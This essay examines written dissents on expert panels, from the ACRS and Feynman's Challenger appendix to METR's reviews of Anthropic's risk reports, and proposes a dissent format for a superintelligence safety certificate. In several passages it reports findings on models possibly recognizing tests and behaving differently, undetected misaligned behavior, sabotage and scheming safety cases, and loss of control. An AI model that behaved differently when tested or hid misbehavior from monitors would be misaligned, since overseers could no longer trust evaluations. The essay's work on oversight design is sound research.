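The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress created, reviews license applications before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission votes on them. It publishes its advice as a letter, to which any member can attach signed "additional comments". The comments may oppose the committee's recommendation, or accept it and raise a technical point that the others thought less important. A commissioner who isn't a specialist can therefore find out which member objected, and to which calculation, before deciding.

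### Feynman's appendix

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He agreed with his colleagues that a seal in one of the booster rockets had failed, so his separate text, Appendix F of the commission's report, was closer to a concurring opinion than a dissent. Its main contribution was a numerical estimate of the risk.

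Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also recalled asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight. Two engineers gave answers equivalent to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000.

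Feynman checked these figures against the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Because that record included early mistakes, he thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for a mature design. He wrote that with special care NASA might get below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. He also rejected the argument that the seals must be safe because earlier flights had survived damage to them, comparing it to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

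The shuttle flew 110 more times after Challenger and was lost once more, when Columbia broke up in 2003. If the chance of loss on each flight is *p*, the chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹¹⁰

That comes to 67% if *p* is 1 in 100, and about 0.1% if it is 1 in 100,000. One accident cannot establish the true rate, and NASA had redesigned the seals in the meantime, but the result makes the managers' figure very hard to believe. Looking back in 2011, NASA analysts estimated the risk on the earliest flights at roughly one in ten, so Feynman may have been too optimistic.

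Richard Feynman had to bargain to get his appendix to the Challenger report published. He sent the commission's chairman, William Rogers, a telegram asking him to take Feynman's signature off the report unless Rogers dropped a proposed tenth recommendation, which urged the country to keep supporting NASA, and printed the appendix without changes. Rogers moved the recommendation's praise of NASA into a closing remark and printed the appendix. Like Brandeis's leverage over his colleagues, such bargaining works only if a body wants to look unanimous.

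Nobody had to reply to Appendix F, Richard Feynman's addition to the Challenger report, and the commission's nine recommendations did not adopt its estimate of the shuttle's risk of failure. Investigators of the Columbia accident found that managers had again treated the safe return of damaged shuttles as evidence that the damage was harmless. Feynman's appendix is now much better known than the report, but it did not change how NASA judged that kind of evidence.

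### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies assess the risk of their own models, and outside organizations have begun to publish reviews of those assessments. The reviewers have no vote, but they put their disagreements in writing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss, though it thought this unlikely.

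METR has usually accepted the company's conclusion but disputed the argument for it, as a concurring judge does. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, because the model might recognize a test and behave differently. It also acknowledged that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

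The next review, in May, came closer to a dissent. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. It would "likely disagree" based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the disputed claims one by one. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest option was "less than 50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would have been compatible with a risk of 49%. Five of the 16 at first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their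 answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. It then published two versions of the review and recommended the first, which assessed the report as it stood on April 27. The second left out two objections because METR expected Anthropic to fix the problems. One objection was about the missing answer, and the other was that the risk report's description of the survey had left out the word "modest". These are small corrections, much like the ones Brandeis won with his draft dissents, but the public can see METR's original objections because the first version includes them.

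Another of METR's objections in May looks more important in hindsight. Anthropic had treated the danger as low because its model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that research could speed up dramatically well before full automation, for instance if AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

The most serious disagreement, in November, was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it fit two years of research progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring in place by then. In August it reported that its models had not reached the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that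 the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. Its best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

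Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR, but she took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted text. She points out that Anthropic said in its stock-market listing filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. So within three months the company had moved much of the way toward its critics' position, although its internal data may have persuaded it rather than their criticism.

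Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He did not address whether the July models had crossed the threshold, but he promised a company report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

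McCandlish also defended the redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing a roadmap for competitors would make the danger worse. He may be right, but a judge's dissent persuades later readers by its reasons, and here readers have to take most of the reasons on trust. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

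### Who controls the reviewer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's published rules for managing dangerous models, requires outside reviewers to state whether they disagree with any key claim and why. The company asks them to publish their reviews within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to criticize the company. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, another senior employee, make the final decision about the risk. The section on outside review does not require either of them to answer a reviewer's objections, so McCandlish's reply was voluntary.

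Anthropic chooses its reviewers. Most dissents by party-appointed arbitrators favor the party that appointed them, but METR's disagreements have gone against Anthropic. METR does not accept payment for its reviews, but KSL reports that AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it needs for its research. It would have less to study if it offended all of them.

The policy makes an outside review compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and has heavily redacted its public report. The August dispute was about the first condition. A company that wrongly decided its model was below the threshold would also avoid the review that might correct the mistake. In this case Anthropic invited METR anyway. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a second way to start a review by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that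 helps oversee the company, request one and approve the reviewers. After the August report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Trust had not used this power.

Anthropic's control over publication has varied. It could veto publication of the spring and October reviews altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. They signed that review with their own names, but METR published the November reviews under only its own name, so readers can't tell whether its staff were unanimous.

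### Minority views on AI expert panels

Most of the expert panels that governments have set up for AI summarize research and do not vote on whether a project may go ahead, so members have no ruling to dissent from. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, had advisers from about thirty countries and more than 100 contributors. It describes disagreements, for example over how likely people are to lose control of advanced systems, but does not identify which contributors hold which view, and nobody is obliged to respond to the differing views.

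The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets a scientific panel send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give reasons, and the Commission can then investigate the model. The Act does not give outvoted experts the right to publish a dissent, and it leaves the panel's working rules to a separate Commission regulation. Experts who are outvoted when the panel decides against an alert need that right more than those who are outvoted when it sends one, because the public may otherwise never learn that the panel considered the question.

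The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary for governments. Its founding resolution does not appear to specify how members should record disagreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the UN panel resembles in some ways, must represent differing scientific views in its reports where appropriate, and governments that disagree when they approve a report can ask for their objection to be recorded. If the same rule applied to the Statement on Superintelligence's condition of broad scientific consensus, readers would learn which governments doubted that scientists broadly agreed, but not necessarily which scientists did.

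Meta's Oversight Board is the closest to a court, although it rules on speech, not AI safety. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created it to review decisions about users' posts and accounts, and has promised to carry out its rulings on individual cases. The Board's decisions can include dissenting members' reasons, but attribute them only to "a minority". Meta must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations within 60 days, but doesn't have to respond to the minority.

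In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the company had set no time limit. A minority also wanted Facebook to make suspended users admit wrongdoing and promise to follow the rules before they could return. Facebook responded with a two-year suspension, and restored Trump's account in February 2023 without requiring an admission. The minority's opinion was unsigned, so nobody outside the Board knows which members held it.

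## What a written, citable dissent would add to a certificate of safety

No panel exists to certify that superintelligence is safe, so the case for allowing written dissents from such a certificate depends on how well the experience of courts, regulators and outside reviewers would carry over. Courts can overrule themselves in a later case, but a panel that wrongly certified superintelligence might never get the chance. Judges also argue mostly about what the law should be, whereas panel members would argue about what will happen.

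### A ruling that nobody could overrule

Charles Evans Hughes's defense of dissent depends on a later court being able to correct the error. If a panel wrongly certified a superintelligence and people lost control of it, there might be nobody left to reconsider the ruling. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity "would be unable to recover from failures". If so, a dissenter might be proved right only after it was too late to correct the ruling.

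Some experts reject that premise. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It compares Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether a large population of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. A panel that included both men would disagree about how reversible its own ruling was.

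Courts also make decisions they cannot undo. Judges can overturn a conviction after an execution, but they cannot bring back the prisoner. Courts therefore do more of the checking beforehand. They can postpone an execution while they consider an appeal, and most American states with the death penalty require an appeal court to review every death sentence, even if the prisoner does not ask for it.

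A panel could do something similar by giving permission in stages. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample decision record for a company named RobotCorp. The record covers only whether the company should keep investing in the safety controls and evidence it would need to justify deploying a product. Managers would decide on deployment at a later review. The record also lists the consequences of a mistake and whether the company could reverse it. Stopping the safety work, for example, would be reversible.

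For superintelligence, the panel might first allow only work on safety controls, then training up to a set limit, then use inside an isolated facility, and only later outside it. It could, for instance, raise the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in steps. Dissents written at one stage would be read at the next, perhaps months later, before anyone had taken the irreversible step.

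The stages could also depend on what the system can do without human approval. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), a preprint, proposes boundaries around three powers: making irreversible decisions, mobilizing physical resources, and expanding itself. It argues that safety does not require proof that advanced systems are always correct, as long as no single part of the whole can release irreversible power. A panel might find it easier to certify that a system lacks these powers than that it would always use them well. But a system much more capable than its supervisors might acquire powers that nobody granted it.

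Stages make the irreversible step smaller but do not remove it. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. If they are right, the most important dissent would concern permission to train, when all the evidence would come from weaker systems. Public use provided reassurance when METR assessed Claude Opus 4.6, but here it would come only after the step the panel was trying to judge.

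### Arguments about what will happen

No experiment could have settled whether the US Constitution protects gay couples' intimate choices, so Stevens's dissent in *Bowers* could prevail only once later judges found it convincing. Most disputes over existential risk from AI are different. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic arguments about this risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers, and judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions. They then looked for root disagreements, which do not follow from any other disagreement within the pair. On average, 40.1% of these concerned causes, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts and only 11.1% values.

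These figures come from podcast guests, and language models did the sorting. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer missing premises, which could hide some conflicts. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This is better evidence that the arguments were extracted accurately than that the disagreements were classified correctly.

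If a panel divided in roughly the same way, its members could settle more of their differences with evidence than judges can. Koçak and colleagues expect forecasts to improve as evidence accumulates, and research to narrow disputes about causes. But they cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views worked together for months and barely converged. A dissenter should probably not expect to persuade the majority, and the dissent is most likely to help people who have not yet made up their minds.

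Evidence also has to arrive in time for the panel to act on it. Nobody can check whether people will keep control of a superintelligence until one exists, but members could test some of their premises earlier. Suppose the majority expects a method of supervision that works on today's systems to work on stronger ones. A dissenter could predict that it will start to fail at the next stage of training, and the panel could check before allowing the stage after that. The most useful objections here are ones that events can test quickly, as they tested Jaczko's on the Vogtle reactors, rather than ones like the doubts about Mysimba's effect on the heart.

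Unlike a court, which must usually decide for one side, the panel would have the advantage of being able to say that it doesn't know yet. A member who opposed certification would only have to show that the evidence did not establish that superintelligence was safe, rather than prove that it was dangerous. This would make a dissent narrower and easier to argue. It would not help with disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, where panel members would be in much the same position as judges.

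Hughes wrote for a future court, but a dissenter on this panel would need readers who could act immediately, such as legislators with the power to delay the next stage, governments paying for it, or the next group of reviewers. Ginsburg's *Ledbetter* dissent is a better model than Harlan's in *Plessy* because she told Congress what it could change.

### What readers would gain

The best-supported benefit of a written dissent is that it shows exactly which premise is in dispute. In May, METR rated five claims from Anthropic's risk report separately for the quality of the reasoning, the information provided, and whether METR agreed. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it was "uncertain" whether a model's inability to fully automate research was enough to make the risk low. A vote on the conclusion would have recorded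 only that METR agreed.

A review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a disputed premise in the same way. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need to match the most skilled humans at concealment to cause severe harm, partly because ordinary oversight stops less skilled employees from causing it. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, replied by citing two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change that passed the usual checks caused the damage, though nobody had hidden anything.

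DeepMind could answer that its argument was about sabotage, not accidents, and the Knight Capital loss falls below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm. But readers can now see which premise to argue about. People often leave such premises unstated. Koçak and colleagues found at least one implicit premise in 76% of the arguments they examined, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Writing alone does not solve this, so a panel's rules should require dissenters to state the premise they reject.

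A published dissent also puts a reasoned challenge beside the majority's text. Bowman and colleagues largely accepted the two reviews that accompanied Anthropic's 2025 risk report but did not endorse every concern, and they chose not to delay publication until everyone agreed. METR says that its review and Anthropic's report were both revised several times during the exchange. Criticism can therefore change a safety document before publication. There is less evidence that it changes decisions, as none of these reviews appears to have stopped a company from releasing a model.

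Barrett and colleagues explain that the challenge may need to come from someone trying to prove the case wrong, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. The reviewers therefore set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against central parts of DeepMind's case. They also read DeepMind's case separately before discussing it, so that nobody's first impression would dominate. A panel could ask members to record their doubts before its first joint discussion, which might produce some dissents that group pressure would otherwise prevent.

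Dissents could also show legislators and the public how firm a finding is. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom "is expected to endorse every single point". Readers can't tell from this whether all forty experts supported a given sentence or only twenty-five did. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, but the report smooths it over.

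A vote count with dissents would be more informative but still imprecise. Members who have doubts may keep quiet, as many appeals judges seem to, and a bare vote mixes estimates of the risk with willingness to accept it. The panel could ask each member to publish both her estimate of the chance of catastrophe and the highest chance she would accept. Readers would then see whether a 9–3 vote reflected different forecasts or different attitudes to risk. The estimates would be rough, and politicians might treat them as measurements. Governments also seem to comply more slowly with split rulings, which would be a drawback because a certifying panel's refusals would need prompt compliance.

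The least certain benefit is that later reviewers could cite the dissent. Judges rarely cite dissents, and panel members would probably ignore many too. Citation would be more likely if permission were granted in stages, because the next reviewers would be considering the same project within months. A specific request in the dissent would also help. For example, METR recommended making Anthropic's staff survey more precise by adding an answer such as "less than 1%", and anyone who reads the next survey can check whether Anthropic did so.

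### Can a split panel show a broad consensus?

The Statement on Superintelligence makes "broad scientific consensus" a condition for lifting its proposed ban. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) calls expert consensus critical to international cooperation on new technologies, so governments will want their experts to present a single view. But a divided expert panel could still provide evidence of a broad consensus, depending on how many members disagreed and about what.

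Published proposals and rules differ on how much agreement a report needs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested, before the UN panel existed, that an advisory council should approve its reports by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. It also provided for notes of dissenting opinions. On a body of forty, a report could pass despite as many as thirteen objections.

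The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the EU's scientific panel send a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model by a simple majority of its members. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 experts in June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so 31 votes are enough. It makes sense to require fewer votes for raising an alarm than for declaring a system safe, so a certificate should need considerably more than a simple majority.

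A small panel is also a poor measure of what scientists in general think. If 80% of qualified researchers believed a project was safe, twelve chosen at random would all vote "safe" only about 7% of the time. If opinion were evenly divided, nine or more of the twelve would still vote "safe" about 7% of the time. Governments would not choose members at random, so the vote would be even weaker evidence of general opinion. A certificate that claims scientific consensus should therefore rest on a wide survey as well as the panel's written opinions.

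The subject of a dissent matters as much as the number of dissenters. If two of twelve members share the majority's estimate of the risk but think the risk is unacceptable, their dissent does not count against a scientific consensus about the risk. If the two are the panel's only specialists in testing AI systems for deception, and they think the tests did not work, a 10–2 vote is much weaker evidence than it looks. The majority could still be right, but calling the finding a consensus would mislead people. So a split finding can meet the Statement's first condition if the dissenters are few and do not include a large share of the experts on any premise the certificate depends on. Readers need the dissenters' written reasons to apply that test.

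### What the dissent would contain

A certification dissent would need to be easier to check than a judicial one. Judges can organize their dissents however they like, and many of the best are memorable for their style. The example in the table, including its numbers, is invented. In it, a member objects to a certificate that allows a company to use a new system inside an isolated facility.

| Paragraph | Contents | Invented example |
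|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim disputed | The majority's claim, with its paragraph number, and whether the ruling depends on it | Paragraph 14: the system obeys its limits equally well in tests and in ordinary work. The ruling depends on this. |
| 2. Kind of disagreement | Fact, forecast, cause, definition or value | Cause: the system obeys in tests partly because it recognizes them. |
| 3. Evidence | The evidence for the objection, noting anything confidential | The system's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 40 of 500 safety tests. |
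| 4. What would prove the majority wrong | A result that the dissenter expects | The system breaks its limits at least twice as often when evaluators disguise a test as ordinary work. |
| 5. What would prove the dissenter wrong | A result that would make her withdraw the objection | An outside team runs 2,000 disguised tests and finds no meaningful difference. |
| 6. Reopening trigger | The event, the deadline, and what happens in the meantime | After three breaches within 30 days, the panel meets within 14 days, and the company stops using the system until it rules. |

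Reviews of AI companies already use much of this form. METR quotes the claim it disputes, classifies the problem and grades its severity as "minor", "significant" or "critical". A critical issue would probably affect the report's main conclusion. METR also tries to mark where it has relied on non-public evidence. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who withhold evidence state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and let trusted reviewers examine it. A dissenter could do the same, putting the evidence in a confidential annex and keeping the objection itself public.

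Paragraphs 4 and 5 would constrain both sides. The majority would know in advance which result would count against it, so it could not easily explain that result away. The dissenter would also have to risk being wrong. Some sincere objections could not meet this requirement. A member might think, as Mowshowitz does of proof in general, that no test could establish that a superintelligence is safe. She should still be able to publish that view, but it would give the panel no reason to meet again after any particular test.

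A reopening trigger is a stated event or test result that obliges the panel to review its ruling. Barrett and colleagues found no such trigger in DeepMind's safety case. They recommend including an argument about what observed behavior would invalidate the case, because the developer is working to change the system. For example, DeepMind's case relied partly on Gemini having little situational awareness, a model's understanding of itself and its circumstances, but more of it makes an AI product more useful. Ordinary product improvement could therefore make a certificate out of date.

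The panel's rules would have to specify who sets the trigger. If the majority chose it, they might set the bar too high for any event to reach. If the dissenter chose it alone, she could pick an event that was almost certain to happen and force the panel to revisit a vote she had lost. Both sides could propose a trigger before the vote, and a technical officer outside the panel could choose between them. An independent monitor should also be able to observe the event, since a company might be slow to report results that would suspend its own permission.

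A trigger that relies on visible bad behavior would fail if the system hid that behavior. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR noted minor misaligned behavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that other cases remained undetected. Certificates should therefore also expire on a fixed date and whenever the developer makes a major change to the system. Permission would then lapse unless the panel renewed it, even if the system had shown no warning signs.

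A dissent like this takes time to write. Six people spent about one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case, roughly four months of work for one person, and this produced only a first response to a published document. An outvoted member with no staff could not do the same in the weeks before a ruling. The panel would need to set aside money and technical help for the minority, much as US justices have law clerks whether or not they are in the majority.

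### A worked example

A dissent is useful as a warning only if members dissent more often from wrong certificates than from sound ones. The figures below are invented to show how much this matters. Suppose that 2% of certificates are wrong, and that at least one member dissents from 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 certificates, the results would be:

| | With a dissent | Without a dissent | Total |
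|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Twelve of the 110 certificates with a dissent are wrong, so a dissent raises the chance of error from 2% to about 11%. Without a dissent, the chance falls to 8 in 890, or 0.9%. Even with a dissent, the certificate is much more likely to be sound than wrong. In general, if *w* is the share of certificates that are wrong, *a* the dissent rate for wrong certificates and *b* the rate for sound ones, the chance that a certificate with a dissent is wrong is:

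*wa* / [*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*]

If members also dissented from 60% of the sound certificates, *a* and *b* would be equal and the chance would stay at 2%. Habitual dissents may contain good arguments, but readers learn nothing from the mere fact that somebody dissented.

A second review is worth ordering when its expected savings exceed its cost. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, including the delay, a wrong certificate costs 100, and a review catches 30% of errors. Reviewing a wrong certificate then saves 30 units on average, so a review is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. The panel should therefore review only certificates with a dissent, where the chance is 11%. Those 110 reviews would cost 110 units and catch 3.6 errors on average, which saves 360 units. Reviewing all 1,000 certificates would cost 1,000 units and save only 600.

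If an error costs 1,000 units instead, the bar falls to 0.33%. Even the certificates without a dissent are above it, so the panel should review all of them, which would cost 1,000 units and save 6,000. Wrongly certifying superintelligence could cost many times more, and a dissent would then make no difference to whether a second review was worthwhile.

The dissent would still show the reviewers where to look. If it raised their chance of catching an error from 30% to 50% in the twelve wrong certificates that had a dissent, they would catch 8.4 errors out of 20 instead of 6, which would save another 2,400 units. The gain depends on the reasons in the dissent, since reviewers could not tell from a bare vote against certification which test to repeat.

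Reviewers who read the dissent first might neglect everything else, and eight of the 20 wrong certificates in the example had no dissent. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to do their own risk analysis before reading the developer's. A second panel could have some members start from the dissent and the others work without seeing it.

It would be very hard to measure how often certificates for superintelligence were wrong, because a panel might issue only one final certificate. Earlier stages would help a little, since the panel would issue more certificates for weaker systems and could see which ones it later had to withdraw. The record would also make dissent look less useful than it was, because dissents that persuaded the majority would never be counted.

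### Signed or anonymous

Readers need names to recognize a habitual dissenter, because unsigned dissents don't show whether twelve objections came from twelve people or one. If readers know that one member objects to everything, they can give her vote less weight and still read her reasons. Names would also let readers check whether a dissenter was a specialist on the question in dispute.

But if naming dissenters exposes them to retaliation, fewer members will dissent, and their silence will mislead readers. Suppose in the example that fear reduced the dissent rate for wrong certificates from 60% to 20%, while the rate for sound ones stayed at 10%. A dissent would raise the chance of error only to 3.9%, and the absence of one would lower that chance only to 1.8%, so readers would learn almost nothing from the lack of a dissent.

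The EU's rules for its scientific panel give partial protection. The European Commission's regulation bars members from working for an AI provider during their term, but the Commission appoints them for renewable two-year terms, so they could still worry about reappointment. The panel must publish its opinions, subject to confidentiality. The regulation's list of what it must publish does not include dissents, but the panel's own rules of procedure could add them.

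Signed dissents seem the better choice for a certifying panel if its members serve one long term and have some protection afterwards. The panel should also publish the majority's votes, so that dissenters are not the only members whose positions are known. If a member could show that she faced a serious threat, the panel might publish her dissent under a fixed number, so that readers could follow her record without knowing who she was. On a panel of twelve, this would give her little protection, just as anonymity gave little protection at the WTO.

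### Advice or automatic second review

A dissent with no legal effect would work only if somebody with the power to intervene chose to act on it. Optional reviews have the same weakness, because somebody must choose to request them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request an outside review of the August risk report, and Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, if he were the Trust, he would at minimum request one next time.

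Automatic review of any certificate with a dissent would work like the Canadian appeal as of right. Some members might dissent only to force a second hearing, but a panel could tolerate a good deal of this. In the worked example, with an error costing 100 units, the reviews would be worthwhile until members dissented from about 36% of sound certificates.

EU law has a milder minority trigger. A member of the scientific panel who is leading one of its tasks can ask the Commission to demand information from an AI developer if at least a third of the panel supports the request. On a panel of 60, that means 20 members. The AI Office can still refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, or one that would put confidential data at risk. A certifying panel could use the one-third rule for general objections and keep the Canadian rule, under which one dissent is enough, for narrow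 questions about the tests.

A wrong certificate could do enormous harm, which justifies a second review of every approval of an irreversible step, with or without a dissent. A dissent would require the second body to answer each numbered objection in writing, and the company could continue the stage it already had permission for but not start the next one.

Dissents from refusals need different treatment. If a panel refused to certify a project that three members thought was safe, a second review might correct a serious mistake. If the technology would have cured diseases, people could die during years of delay. But the ban should stay in force during the review. A developer who has wrongly lost a year can still start afterwards, and the reviewers can take the time to repeat the tests that the three members relied on.
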